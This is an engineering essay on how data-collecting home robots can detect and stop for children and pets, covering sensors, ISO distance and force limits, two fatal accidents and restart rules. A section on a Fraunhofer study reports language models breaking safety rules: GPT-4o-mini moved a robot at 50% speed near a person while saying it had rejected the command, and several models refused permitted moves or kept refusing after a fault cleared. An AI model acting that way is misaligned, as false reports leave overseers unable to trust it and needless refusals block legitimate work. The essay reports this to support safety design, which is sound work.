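A presence sensor detects that something is in a zone, and a contact sensor detects touch. Neither identifies what it detects, so neither can mistake a child for a doll. But they also can't tell a child from a box, which is a problem because a data-collecting robot has to reach for boxes.

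| Sensor | Child's hand on the counter | Cat asleep on a low table | Sleeper under a blanket on a sofa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser scanner near the floor | Only if the legs are in its field | No | No |
| Light curtain | As the hand crosses the beams | Only if the cat crosses the beams | No, if already inside |
| Pressure mat | Only if the child stands on it and is heavy enough | No | No |
| Radar | Yes, if nothing metal is in the way | Possibly | Yes, after a few seconds |
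| Capacitive skin | Within a few centimetres | Within a few centimetres | Within a few centimetres |
| Joint-force limit | After contact, if the hand resists | After contact, if the cat resists | After contact |

### Scanners, curtains and mats

A safety laser scanner uses a spinning mirror to send out pulses of infrared light and times the echoes. Light travels 30 cm in a nanosecond, so an echo that returns after 20 nanoseconds comes from something 3 metres away. The pulses sweep out a flat fan, which on a mobile robot usually lies 15 to 20 cm above the floor. Engineers define a field within the fan, and the scanner signals a stop when anything wider than a set size, often 50 or 70 mm, stays in the field for a couple of sweeps. Detection usually takes about a tenth of a second.

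The scanner detects only what crosses its thin fan of light. It detects an adult's shins but misses a hand over a table or a cat on the table. A cat lying on the floor may be below the fan. Kitchen units block the light, so the scanner can't detect a child on the far side of an island.

ISO 13855, the standard on where to place such devices, allows for people who reach over a low field. For a horizontal field H millimetres above the floor, its 2010 edition adds 1,200 − 0.4H millimetres to the required distance, which is 1.12 m for a field at 200 mm. This covers an adult leaning in with an arm outstretched, but it doesn't protect a child already sitting on the worktop. The same edition warns that people may get under a field higher than 300 mm, or higher than 200 mm where there may be children.

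A light curtain is a pair of posts with a row of parallel infrared beams between them, and it signals when something interrupts a beam. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, put one across the open side of a 3 by 1.5 metre cell where a humanoid robot picked up one-inch cubes. The curtain responds in 11 milliseconds, and the robot stops whether a person or the robot itself breaks a beam.

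The spacing of a light curtain's beams sets the smallest body part it can detect. Manufacturers commonly sell curtains with a resolution of 14 mm, for adult fingers, or 30 mm, for adult hands. A toddler's finger is thinner than 14 mm, and a small hand held edge-on might pass some way through a 30 mm curtain before the forearm interrupts a beam. A curtain also detects people only while they are crossing it, so the beams are clear again once somebody has stepped through and is next to the robot.

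A pressure mat closes an electrical contact when somebody stands on it. ISO 13856-1 covers mats that detect people heavier than 35 kg and, for children, heavier than 20 kg. The average child reaches 20 kg at about age six, and a cat weighs 4 or 5 kg, so a mat that meets the standard may not detect a toddler or a cat. Light curtains and mats also need a fixed site. They would suit a bench like the one where Yin and colleagues' robot arm played overnight, but it isn't practical to fence off every table in a house.

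Unlike VLMs, these devices come with a calculated failure rate. To illustrate the calculation, Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens emergency-stop circuit with 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 15,500 years of continuous use. The humanoid in their cell also has an ordinary lidar that halts it in front of obstacles, but they leave it out of the safety case because nobody has established how reliable it is.

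A failure rate like this covers only the job the device is built to do. If a hand passes above a scanner's detection plane, the scanner is still working as designed, so the rate doesn't count the miss.

### Radar and capacitive skins

Radar can detect a person who is lying still, because it can measure breathing. The radar sends out radio waves, and when a chest moves towards it, the echo arrives at a different point in the wave's cycle. If the chest moves by Δ and the wavelength is λ, this shift in phase is

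Δφ = 4πΔ / λ

A 60 GHz radar has a wavelength of 5 mm, so a 1 mm movement shifts the phase by 144°, which is easy to measure. An adult's chest moves several millimetres with each breath.

Radio waves at this frequency pass through blankets and cardboard, so radar could detect the sleeper under a blanket or the child behind a cereal box, two of the hardest cases for a camera. Carmakers already use radar to detect infants left in parked cars.

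An adult at rest takes a breath every three to five seconds, so a radar may need several seconds to detect someone who is lying still. The check works best while the robot is standing still and before its arm starts, because driving makes everything move relative to the radar, and a moving arm produces much stronger echoes than a chest does. Metal blocks the waves, so the radar would miss anyone behind a fridge. Plasterboard lets many of them through, so a person in the next room may trigger a false alarm. A fan or a fluttering curtain may also trigger one. A sleeping cat's breathing should be measurable in principle, but its echo is weaker than a person's, and manufacturers generally specify their radars for people.

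A capacitive skin is a layer of electrodes over the robot's arm or gripper that produces a weak electric field. Anything that conducts electricity changes the field as it comes near, including a body, which is mostly salty water. The effect fades quickly with distance, so the range is usually between a few centimetres and about 30 cm.

This sensor responds to what a thing is made of, so it could help a robot avoid mistaking a person or pet for an object. An empty glove hardly changes the sensor's field, but a glove with a hand in it changes it a lot. The same goes for an empty sleeve and a worn one, or a soft toy and a cat. A gripper could measure the field just before it closes and back off if the reading is too high for the object named in the task. It would also back off from harmless objects such as a full mug, a metal pan, an apple or a wet sponge. But most of AutoRT's scripted attempts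 failed, so a few more abandoned attempts would matter little.

Short range is the main weakness of a capacitive skin. An arm moving at 25 cm per second towards a sleeping cat takes 0.4 seconds to cover 10 cm, which should be enough time to stop. A hand darting towards the gripper at 2 metres per second covers 10 cm in 0.05 seconds.

### The death in Goseong

An accident in South Korea shows what can happen when a machine acts on a sensor that cannot identify what it detects. On the evening of 7 November 2023, a robot that lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets killed a man at a paprika sorting centre in Goseong. The man, a robotics company worker in his 40s, was checking the robot's sensor when its gripper seized him and pressed him against a conveyor belt, crushing his face and chest.

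A robot in South Korea crushed a man to death. One of the first reports, Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box*, said police believed the sensor had mistaken him for a box. The Independent's *South Korea robot crushes man to death after confusing him with box* reports that trouble with the sensor had already delayed a planned test run by two days.

Kim, in *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death at a vegetable packing*, reports that a day later police had come to think human error more likely than a fault in the machine. An official speaking anonymously said security video showed the man approaching the robot with a box in his hands, which had probably triggered it. He called it "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box". Police were still checking the machine for defects, and no outcome of the investigation appears to have been published. It is still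 unclear whether the sensor reacted to the man or the box, whether it was faulty, or why the robot could move with somebody within its reach.

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, still records only the first version and lists AI as the main cause. The head of investigations at Goseong's police station had said that the robot simply moved boxes onto pallets and was not an advanced, AI-powered machine.

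The two accounts have much the same implication for a robot that proposes its own tasks, because in both, a signal meaning "something is here" triggered the grip. If the sensor reacted to the man, it detected a body where a box was expected. If it reacted to the box, it detected the box correctly but had no way to detect the person holding it, much like a VLM that correctly lists a cup and leaves out the hand around it.

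A safety scanner produces nearly the same signal, but engineers connect it so that it can only stop the machine. AutoRT's rule of closing the gripper when the arm stalls short of its target is closer to what happened in Goseong. A team that adds presence or contact sensors to such a robot should check that no part of the picking program uses their output to trigger a grasp.

### How far away a person has to be

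A sensor can only help if it registers a person early enough for the robot to stop. The standards for industrial robots turn this into a minimum distance:

S = v_h × (t_r + t_s) + v_r × t_r + d + m

v_h is the person's walking speed and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. The reaction time t_r runs from the moment the person comes too close until the robot starts to brake, t_s is the time it takes to brake, and d is the distance it travels while braking. The margin m allows for errors in measuring both positions and for how far a body part can get into the zone before the sensor registers it. The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share space with people. IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company, reports that ISO has since incorporated the specification into ISO 10218-2. The current edition of that standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part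 2*, took effect in 2025 and covers minimum separation distances for complete robot installations.

Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the speed the standards assume, while the robot moves towards them at 0.5 metres per second. The robot takes 0.4 seconds to stop, and its braking distance and the margins add 0.3 m. If a sensor reacts in 0.1 seconds, the person covers 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.80 m before the robot stops, and the robot covers 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 m before it starts braking, so the required separation is 1.15 m. If the robot has to wait 2 seconds for a VLM's reply, the person covers 3.84 m and the robot 1 m, and the required separation is about 5.1 m.

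Each extra second of delay adds 2.1 m, which makes it easy to fill in other cases:

| What detects the person | Reaction time | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|
| Safety laser scanner | 0.1 s | 1.15 m |
| VLM that answers in a second | 1 s | 3.0 m |
| Camera detector on an overloaded processor | 1.5 s | 4.1 m |
| VLM that answers in two seconds | 2 s | 5.1 m |
| General-purpose model reviewing each action | 20 s | 43 m |

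The delays of 1.5 and 20 seconds come from Khemani et al. and Zhu et al. The largest distances are somewhat inflated, because an arm on a stationary base runs out of reach after a second or two. But the person's walking accounts for most of the total, and a family kitchen is rarely as much as 5 metres across. A robot that relied on a VLM with a two-second delay would have to stop whenever anybody was in the room.

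A floor-level scanner needs more distance than the 1.15 m in the table if it also has to protect people who reach over its beam. Adding the 1.12 m from ISO 13855 brings the distance to about 2.3 m. The standard uses a speed of 2 metres per second for fast-moving hands.

The stopping time matters as much as the sensor. Ding and colleagues' humanoid would fall over if its power were cut, so it must first reach a balanced standstill, which takes 0.3 to 1.0 seconds. They put the worst-case total stopping time at about 1.1 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.76 m in that time, which is more than the shorter side of the cell, and the robot may be walking towards the curtain as well. Their total assumes that the wireless stop signal arrives within its usual 39 milliseconds, but the system allows delays of up to 192 milliseconds before it halts the robot by default, which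 would bring the total to nearly 1.3 seconds.

Small children and pets can move faster than 1.6 metres per second. With the fast sensor, the required distance would be 1.85 m for a child running at 3 metres per second and 4.35 m for a cat bolting at 8 metres per second. A child or pet may also be within that distance before the robot begins. The child at the counter is a few centimetres from the sponge, so by this rule the arm shouldn't start, just as under a scene veto.

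People may want more distance than physical safety requires. In *CALM*, Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2027) had a humanoid just under 1.2 metres tall walk towards 41 seated adults, who clicked a mouse to stop it when they became uncomfortable. When the robot walked with its arms stretched 45 cm in front of it, people stopped it 31 to 36 cm further away than when its arms hung down, so they let its hands come somewhat closer than they had let its body come. For a robot that reaches for things, the distance should be measured from the gripper, not the base. The participants were 18 to 44 years old and each was waiting to use a stop button, so the test differs from a toddler's encounter with a robot.

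### After contact

The standards also allow a robot to touch people, but not hard enough to hurt them. Many arms detect contact by comparing the torque at each joint with the torque that the arm's own weight and movement should produce. A push of F newtons at a distance of r metres from a joint adds a torque of up to F × r. If the arm stops when the difference reaches 6 newton-metres, a push 0.6 m from the joint stops it at 10 N. A push 0.1 m from the joint has to reach 60 N, and a push aimed straight at the joint adds no torque there.

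Squeezing is a bigger gap for sensors in the arm's joints. When two gripper fingers close on a child's hand, they push with equal force from opposite sides. The forces cancel, so the joints register almost nothing, however hard the grip is. The gripper therefore needs its own force limit. Accident figures suggest how much this matters. Asia Business Daily reports that 187 of the 355 people killed or injured by industrial robots in Korea between 2011 and 2020 had been caught or pinched.

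A force limit responds to resistance, so it can also miss light bodies. An arm that pins a cat against a wall will probably reach its limit, but one that pushes a kitten across a table may never meet enough resistance to stop, even if the kitten falls off the edge.

ISO/TS 15066 limits contact force by body region. A robot may press on a hand or its fingers with up to 140 N and on the face with up to 65 N. Brief impacts may be twice as strong on most of the body, but the specification permits none on the head. The pressure limits are based on a University of Mainz study in which researchers pressed a probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt.

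There appears to be no equivalent table for children, and the adult figures are a poor guide. A force of 140 N equals the weight of about 14 kg, more than the average two-year-old weighs. A child's smaller hand spreads the force over less area. If 140 N presses on 2 cm² of an adult's hand, the pressure is 70 N/cm², and on 1 cm² of a child's hand it is 140 N/cm². Children's bones are also still growing.

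ISO's industrial standard, *Robotics* (2025), does not cover homes. It sets the requirements for the robot itself and excludes consumer products and service robots in places open to the public. ISO 13482, from 2014, covers personal care robots, such as those that fetch things around the house. It deals mainly with harm to people, but it also counts domestic animals and property among the "safety-related objects" that a robot should not harm. It has no table of permitted forces for animals or children, so manufacturers have to work out limits in their own risk assessments. ISO's draft revision widens the standard to service robots in general. In the United States, UL 3300 covers robots for service, education and entertainment, among other uses, and many of these will meet children who have had no instructions.

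A team that collects data in homes could set its gripper far below the adult limit without losing much. AutoRT's rules already barred anything heavier than a book. A two-fingered gripper holds an object by friction, so each finger has to press with a force of at least

N = m × g / (2μ)

where m is the object's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the coefficient of friction. For a 1 kg book and a coefficient of 0.5, that is about 10 N, or one-fourteenth of the limit for an adult's hand. The same 10 N on a kitten's ribs could still do harm.

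## When should the robot stop, and when may it start again?

A weak grip limits the harm after contact, but a kitten is better off if the arm stops before it gets there. A halt rule needs a trigger, which makes the robot stop, an action, which is what the arm and gripper do next, and a restart condition, which has to hold before the robot moves again. For the robot at the kitchen counter, the rule could look like this:

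| Trigger | Action | Restart |
|---|---|---|
| Living being in view while the robot is choosing a task | Skip the scene | By itself, with a new picture or in another place |
| Living being within reach before the arm moves | Keep the arm still | By itself, after several seconds with nobody detected |
| Living being near the target or the arm's path during a movement | Stop the arm; reopen the gripper if it was closing | After a person has looked and pressed reset |
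| Unidentified region next to the target | Look again from another angle | By itself, if the region turns out to be an object |
| Camera lost, or its picture out of date | Stop the arm | After a person has looked and pressed reset |
| Force above the limit | Stop the arm and ease the grip | After a person has looked and pressed reset |

Software needs a testable definition of an unidentified region, such as something solid that the depth camera shows within 10 cm of the sponge and that neither the VLM's list nor the detector accounts for. It could be a crumpled napkin, or four fingertips that both models missed. Cruise's software treated unidentified things as people after a collision. A picking robot can't do that for a whole room, but it loses little by doing so within 10 cm of one target. This rule doesn't help if the VLM has called the fingers a glove, because the region then counts as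 identified.

The robot should stop when it loses a camera, but some losses are harder to detect than others. If somebody pulls out the cable, the software gets an error. A frozen video feed keeps delivering its last picture, which may show an empty counter, so the software has to read the time stamp on every frame and treat an old frame as missing. A tea towel over the lens is harder to catch because the camera keeps sending new frames, even though they show nothing of the room.

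### Before the arm moves, and while it moves

The image a task proposal is based on goes out of date while the models process it. In *RT-SAFE*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such delays in a simulated city, where eight vision-language models (VLMs) steered an agent along 36 routes past pedestrians and vehicles. In one version the simulator paused while the model decided, and in the other the street kept moving. On the busiest streets, agents reached their destinations about equally often, in 91.3% of trips with the pause and 94.1% without it. But without the pause, collisions rose from 3.3 to 40.7 per trip, and about 84% of them happened while the model was deciding.

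This twelvefold rise overstates the danger for a robot arm. In most of those collisions, others ran into the agent while it waited for its next instruction, whereas real pedestrians would mostly walk around it. Collisions during the agent's own movements are a closer comparison, and they nearly doubled, from 3.3 to 6.4. The prompts also differed between the two versions, so the delay may not explain the whole rise.

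Xu and colleagues got worse results overall when they raised the models' reasoning effort above the default. Collisions during movement fell slightly, to 5.9, but the total rose to 62.0. One model, Fable, took 5.8 seconds to respond at medium effort and 51.9 seconds at a higher setting.

The robot's check for people and animals should change during an episode. While the robot is choosing a task, its arm is still, so a slow VLM has time to run the check. Just before the arm starts, the robot should take a new picture, run a fast detector on it and drop the task if anything near the target has changed. While the arm is moving, only fast checks are useful.

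The safety layer that Zhu and colleagues built covers the start of a movement well but has gaps later. During a long movement, it pauses for review only before the robot opens its gripper or pours something, and the team acknowledges that it doesn't monitor other hazards. It reviews opening the gripper because a dropped phone may land in water. If a robot may have mistaken fingers for a sponge, the danger is in closing the gripper, so a team collecting data would have to add a review before that step.

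Such a team would also have to change what happens after a rejection. In LEASH, only the review before planning can end a task directly. If the reviewer blocks a later step, the controlling model proposes another, such as a detour around a laptop. That suits a robot with a job to finish, but a rejection beside a child should end the task.

### Stopping without causing harm

Engineers distinguish a protective stop, which a safeguard such as a light curtain triggers, from an emergency stop, which a person triggers by pressing a button. The electrical standard EN 60204-1 also sorts stops by what happens to the power:

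- Category 0 cuts the power at once.
- Category 1 brakes under control and then cuts the power.
- Category 2 brakes under control and leaves the power on.

If the gripper has closed on a child's finger and the software freezes the whole robot, the gripper motor holds its position and keeps squeezing. Cutting the power may not free the finger either, because manufacturers design many grippers to hold on when the power fails so that they don't drop their load. Opening the gripper would free the finger, but it would be the wrong response if the robot were holding a full mug above the child's head.

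The software can choose between these responses based on what the gripper was doing. If the gripper was closing or had only just closed, it should open. If it had already lifted something, it should hold on until a person takes over. Neither response suits a kitten that the robot has already lifted, so the robot should probably lower its arm slowly and then open the gripper.

An arm without power sags unless brakes hold it up. Some cheap arms have no brakes. Many industrial arms have brakes that lock when the power goes out, but these take a moment to engage. A freely falling object drops about 5 cm in a tenth of a second. Friction in the gears usually makes an arm drop much less than that, but a hand flat on the counter may be only a few centimetres below the gripper.

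A halt also has to cancel the episode. If it only froze the arm, AutoRT's picking program would keep running, and its rule for stalled arms could close the gripper.

### Robots that fall over

Walking robots are the hardest to stop safely. Machine safety standards assume that a machine is safe once its power is off, but a two-legged robot is safe only while it stands still and balances, which takes working motors, sensors and software. Ding and colleagues at Siemens call this the "fail-passive gap". The Unitree G1 robot in their 2026 feasibility study weighs about 35 kg, so it could badly injure a toddler if it fell on one.

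They found the gap by comparing their humanoid's cell with a conventional Siemens emergency-stop circuit. In the conventional circuit, a pair of switches cuts the power, with a calculated rate of about 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour. In the humanoid's cell, a wireless message and the robot's balancing software replace those switches. Nobody has established a failure rate for that software, and the robot's onboard computer has no safety rating. Engineers can evaluate the light curtain and the safety controller by established methods, but not the robot's response to them, so they can't certify the whole chain.

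How quickly the robot can stop depends on where it is in its stride. It can slow down fast with both feet on the ground, but with one foot in the air it has to place that foot first, and stopping too abruptly can tip it over. So it has to keep enough distance from people to stop in time even at the worst point in its stride.

Ding and colleagues tested what happens when the robot loses contact with the safety controller. They broke the connection in four ways, three times each, and the robot reached a stable stand every time, within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. That is encouraging, but twelve successes are too few to rule out a fall in every twenty or thirty stops. They have not yet published reliability figures for the other stops, such as when somebody crosses the light curtain while the robot is walking. Even after a clean stop, the robot could fall if its software crashed.

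The team tentatively compares its stop to category 1 but leaves the classification open. A stop that keeps the motors on so the robot stays upright looks more like category 2. AutoRT's robots had wheeled bases, so cutting motor power in an emergency stop didn't risk toppling them, as it could with a humanoid running the same software.

### The warehouse death

After a stop, a robot can either restart by itself or wait for a person. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 restarts by itself once the area is clear. In the cell that Ding and colleagues built, the safety controller keeps the robot stopped until somebody clears the light curtain or releases the emergency-stop button, and then confirms on a control panel that work may resume. This follows the principle of no automatic restart in EN 60204-1 and in EN ISO 13850, the standard on emergency stops.

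A death in Washington State shows the danger of an automatic restart. In December 2015, a 45-year-old dock coordinator was working in a water bottling company's warehouse, where driverless forklifts moved pallets of bottles. The forklifts steered by laser and carried sensors to detect objects or people in their path. According to the Washington State FACE Program's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018), when a sensor detected something, the forklift stopped and sounded an alarm until a worker removed the obstacle, and then it immediately carried on.

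According to the manufacturer's manual, workers were supposed to press the emergency stop before removing anything, which would have kept the vehicle still until somebody reset it by hand. But long strips of plastic wrap often tore off the pallets and stuck to the forks, and employees said the strips frequently set off the alarms.

That day an alarm sounded, and soon afterwards a colleague heard noises over the radio. He found the coordinator slumped over one of the vehicles, which then started to move again. The colleague pressed the emergency stop, but the coordinator died of his injuries. Investigators believe the coordinator had bent or knelt under the raised forks to pull out a strip of plastic without first pressing the emergency stop. He was probably outside the sensors' field, so when the plastic came away, the vehicle registered a clear path and lowered the forks onto him.

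The investigators' account rests on preliminary data, and nobody saw the start of the accident. If the account is right, the sensors worked as designed, because the obstacle was gone. The restart condition covered the path ahead of the vehicle but not the space under the forks, where the vehicle could also kill somebody.

*FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types*, by Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, reports that investigators advised employers to write the manufacturer's requirements into company procedures, train workers and check that they comply. None of these measures changes the vehicle. A forklift that stayed still until somebody pressed a reset button placed out of reach of the forks would have protected a worker who forgot the procedure.

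The same danger exists on a smaller scale for people who look after data-collecting robots. Ahn and colleagues mention that supervisors occasionally reset the scene by hand, reaching into the arm's workspace. A robot that stops when it sees a hand and restarts when the hand leaves the picture might start moving while the supervisor is bending down to pick up a fallen mug. Pressing the emergency stop before reaching in prevents this.

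### When is the area clear?

ISO/TS 15066 allows a robot that has paused for a person to restart automatically once the person has left the shared space, if safety-rated equipment monitors that space. However, Google DeepMind doesn't offer ER 2 as safety-rated, and a VLM that fails to detect a person gives the same output as it would for an empty room.

Missing a person is more dangerous at restart than at the start of an episode, since the robot stopped because somebody was there. Suppose a detector checks ten frames a second and misses the person in one frame out of twenty, at random. A robot that restarts on the first empty frame will restart after about two seconds on average, while the person is still beside it.

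Requiring three seconds of empty frames makes random misses almost harmless, but it doesn't help with a child who has ducked below the edge of the counter and stays there. The software should also take into account where it last detected the person. Somebody who disappeared at the doorway has probably left, while somebody who disappeared in the middle of the kitchen is probably behind or under something. In the second case, the robot should wait for an adult to reset it, or at least look from another side before restarting.

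### Language models as the stop button

Some teams let a language model decide when to halt. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, from the Fraunhofer institute IPA in Stuttgart, tests whether such models follow simple rules about distance. Software gave the models the distance to the nearest person on request, accurate to about 10 cm, so they didn't have to recognise anybody. The prompt set a 30% speed limit within 1 metre of a person, required a stop under 0.5 metres, and gave rules for a lost camera, a low battery and the edge of the workspace.

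The team ran 40 sessions of 100 operator commands each with four models. Some commands were deliberately awkward, such as "ignore the slow speed and just move there". In half the sessions, the model received the full conversation each time, and in the other half it received only the latest 20 messages and a summary of the rest. A violation means the model broke one of the rules, fully or in part.

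| Model | Violations with full history (500 commands) | Violations with recent messages only (500 commands) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19 | 36 |
| Qwen3 8B | 156 | 51 |

Many of the 500 commands came when no rule applied, so dividing the violations by 500 understates how often the models broke a rule when one did apply. Only 3 of the 61 violations by the first three models came when the sensor reading was on the safe side of a limit and the true distance was not, so sensor error explains few of them. In one case the person was 0.6 metres away and the operator asked for 50% speed. GPT-4o-mini checked the sensors and moved the robot at 50%, but wrote that it had rejected the command.

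These are small or older models. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and Qwen3 8B is small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Today's best models would probably break far fewer of these rules. In a physics simulation of the same test, Claude and Gemini broke no rules, and the other two did about as badly as before.

Even the careful models stopped in ways that would be a nuisance. When a person was between 0.5 and 1 metre away, the right response was usually to slow down, but all four models often refused to move. After the camera reconnected, GPT-4o-mini kept refusing commands for up to eight turns, apparently because the earlier message about the lost camera was still in the conversation. In one early run, Gemini called the stop function hundreds of times without finishing its reply, so the robot became unresponsive. The team then limited each reply to 20 calls.

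Even with better judgement, the models would still be limited by their speed. The three cloud models typically took 4 to 6 seconds to handle a command, and Qwen3 took 1.3 seconds, whereas a protective stop reacts in thousandths of a second.

The team therefore recommends splitting the work between fixed monitors and language models. Fixed monitors, which are ordinary programs that compare a reading with a limit, should enforce the stop distance, the speed limit, the lost-camera rule and the battery rule. Another fixed program should interrupt a model that gets stuck in a loop. Language models should handle instructions that can't be checked with a single measurement, such as not handing over a tool blade first, or pausing when the operator seems distracted.

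In a robot that proposes its own tasks, the language model identifies whether something is a hand, and the monitor checks whether the hand is within 10 cm of the gripper. The model should be able to add a stop at any time, for instance when a blanket might be covering a child, but it shouldn't be able to cancel a stop that a monitor has triggered.

### What AutoRT had in place

Ahn and colleagues don't rely on the robot constitution alone, because a model may ignore its prompt. They list some conventional guardrails:

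- Each robot pauses when the force on its joints exceeds a threshold.
- A physical emergency-stop button disengages the robot immediately.
- At least one person supervises the robots and keeps all of them in sight, unless a barricade surrounds the workspace.
- Staff remove objects that are unsafe for a robot to handle before it starts.
- A human operator who is about to carry out a task checks first that it is sensible.

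The robots also had to stay inside a marked region of each building. The list includes no person or animal detector and gives no condition for restarting after a pause. Clearing away knives beforehand is effective, but the same method can't be used for the people who work in the building.

Stopping the robot in time depends heavily on the supervisor, who had three to five mobile robots to watch and sometimes operated one of them by remote control. If the stop button is on the robot and the supervisor is 5 metres away, reaching it takes about three seconds at a brisk walk. In that time, an arm moving at 25 centimetres a second covers three quarters of a metre. A wireless button would save most of that time if the supervisor was looking at the right robot. The published record includes no injuries, but it doesn't show how often a supervisor had to step in.

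### Needless stops

Every halt rule will sometimes stop the robot when nobody is in danger. These false alarms lead to lost data and manual resets. Suppose one person looks after five robots, each of which starts an attempt every two minutes, for a total of 150 attempts an hour. If false alarms halt one attempt in ten and each reset takes a minute, the person spends a quarter of every hour resetting robots.

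The more serious problem comes when staff get tired of the stops and switch the rule off. This has long happened in factories. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) investigated how often and why people in German workplaces disable machine safeguards. According to DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's accident insurers, the main finding was an estimate by about 1,000 safety experts that people had defeated safeguards on at least 37% of stationary industrial machines, permanently or temporarily, often to make the work easier or faster.

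EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) reports a newer survey of 840 safety specialists in German companies. They estimated the share at more than a quarter of all machines and linked the practice to about 10,000 injuries a year, some of them fatal. Management mostly tolerated it.

Both figures are experts' estimates, not inspection counts, and the surveys may have covered different kinds of machine, so the lower second figure doesn't prove that things improved. DGUV notes that safety experts still report as much tampering as before, even though manufacturers and operators now have a duty to remove the incentives for it. No comparable survey seems to exist for research robots, where tampering may be easier. An engineer can disable a halt rule by changing one line in a settings file, while a worker who bridges a guard switch leaves something an inspector can find.

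People are much less tempted to turn off the halt rule when they rarely have to reset a robot by hand. When a detector reports a person before the arm has moved, the robot can skip the scene and drive on without help. If nine out of ten false alarms came at that point, the person with five robots would have one or two resets an hour instead of fifteen. The software can also record every change to the halt rule and restore it at the start of each shift, so that an engineer who turns it off for a test doesn't leave it off for months.

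## How should the checks be combined and tested?

Even a halt rule that nobody switches off stops the arm only if one of its triggers fires. If the VLM, the detector and the presence sensor all miss the child's hand, the arm keeps moving. So it matters both how often each check fails and which checks tend to fail on the same scenes.

| Check | What it can miss | Speed | Typical false alarms | Shares a camera or training data? | Safety-rated version? |
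|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLM | A hand it calls a glove or leaves out; the wearer of a sleeve | About 1 to 20 s per answer | Posters, dolls, harmless tasks it refuses | Usually the detector's camera, and probably similar photographs | No |
| Person and animal detector | Fingertips, sleepers under blankets, species not on its list | 1 to 33 ms per image | Posters, dolls, reflections | Usually the VLM's camera, and probably similar photographs | Apparently none for home or office robots |
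| Presence sensor | Anyone outside its zone; some small or light bodies | 11 ms to 0.1 s; several seconds for radar to detect breathing | Boxes, chairs, the robot itself | Neither | Yes |
| Halt rule | Whatever its triggers miss | Milliseconds to react, plus the time the robot takes to stop | Those of its triggers | Whatever its triggers share | Yes for stop circuits, no for ordinary software |

If the VLM and the detector both use the robot's head camera, a cereal box in front of the hand, a dark kitchen or a smeared lens affects both. An inexpensive second camera on a shelf across the room would partly solve this problem. It would not help with gaps in the training data, such as too few photographs of toddlers on the floor.

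The size of the VLM also affects what it misses. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares SmolVLM2, a compact model, with a larger Qwen model. The compact model's faulty picture captions more often left out key objects entirely, while the larger model's more often misdescribed the scene. The comparison is rough because GPT-4o sorted these failures from the text alone. But a team that runs a small VLM on the robot should expect its descriptions to omit hands more often, and a word search can't find a hand that the description omits.

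### How much does a second check add?

Two checks are independent if a miss by one doesn't make a miss by the other likelier. In general, the chance that both miss is

P(both miss) = P(VLM misses) × P(detector misses, given that the VLM missed)

Suppose a fleet makes 10,000 proposals, 100 of them with a living being in reach, and the VLM misses 5 of those 100. If a detector misses 5% of such scenes regardless of whether the VLM caught them, both checks miss 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 scenes on average, or one in every 40,000 proposals. If the detector instead misses half of the scenes the VLM missed, both checks miss 2.5 on average, ten times as many.

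The two detectors could each miss 5 of the 100 scenes. Nearly all of the independent one's misses would be in scenes that the VLM got right, while half of the overlapping one's would be in scenes that the VLM got wrong. A team that tested either detector without the VLM would measure 95% recall and could not tell which one it had.

Safety engineers don't assume that failures are fully independent, even in simple hardware. In the emergency-stop circuit that Ding and colleagues use as a reference, either of two switches can cut the power, but the calculation assumes that 10% of dangerous faults disable both. If a detector shared 10% of the VLM's misses, 0.5 misses would remain in the example.

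A presence sensor with poor recall can still add more than another image model. If the VLM and the detector both miss 2.5 scenes, a sensor that registers 60% of those reduces the number missed to 1. A third image model with the same blind spots might leave it close to 2.5.

Each check should also be able to block a task alone. Of the 9,900 proposals with nobody in reach, a VLM with a 5% false alarm rate would block 495, and a detector with a 2% rate would block about 188 of the rest. Together they would block about 7% of these proposals. If the software blocked a task only when both checks agreed, false alarms would almost disappear, but it would miss about 10 of the 100 dangerous scenes, twice as many as the VLM alone.

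### Do different models miss the same things?

No published study seems to measure how often a VLM and a person detector overlook the same hand or cat. The closest measurements use other kinds of images.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained image classifiers on small academic collections of handwritten characters, digits and everyday photographs. They varied the training data, the design of the networks and their starting values. Even the most dissimilar networks made errors with a correlation close to 0.60, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. If two checks have the same miss rate p and their misses have correlation ρ, then

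P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.05 and ρ = 0.60, this comes to 3.1%, so about 3 of the 100 scenes with a living being would get past both checks. That is more than would get past with the detector that misses half of what the VLM missed.

Gottschalk and colleagues could train the correlation down to zero, but the individual networks then got worse. Giving the networks different views of the same three-dimensional digit helped more, though not enough to make them independent. The pictures were tiny and had little context, so the figure of 0.60 may not apply to a kitchen. The benefit of a different view probably will carry over, because a hand hidden from the head camera may be visible from the side.

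VLMs from different companies also share weaknesses. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of a picture that a question was about. The answer barely changed for 40% to 97% of the samples, depending on the model and the test. The six VLMs tended to be insensitive to the same pictures, with an average rank correlation of 0.40, and 0.55 on a test that asks whether a given object is in a photograph. Zhang also prints six cases that three models all got wrong with more than 99% confidence, including some where they answered that a clearly visible object was absent.

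These correlations show which pictures the models ignore, not which ones they get wrong, and on one of Zhang's tests ignoring a picture was barely related to getting it wrong. Still, the correlations are a reason not to use a second VLM as the only backup.

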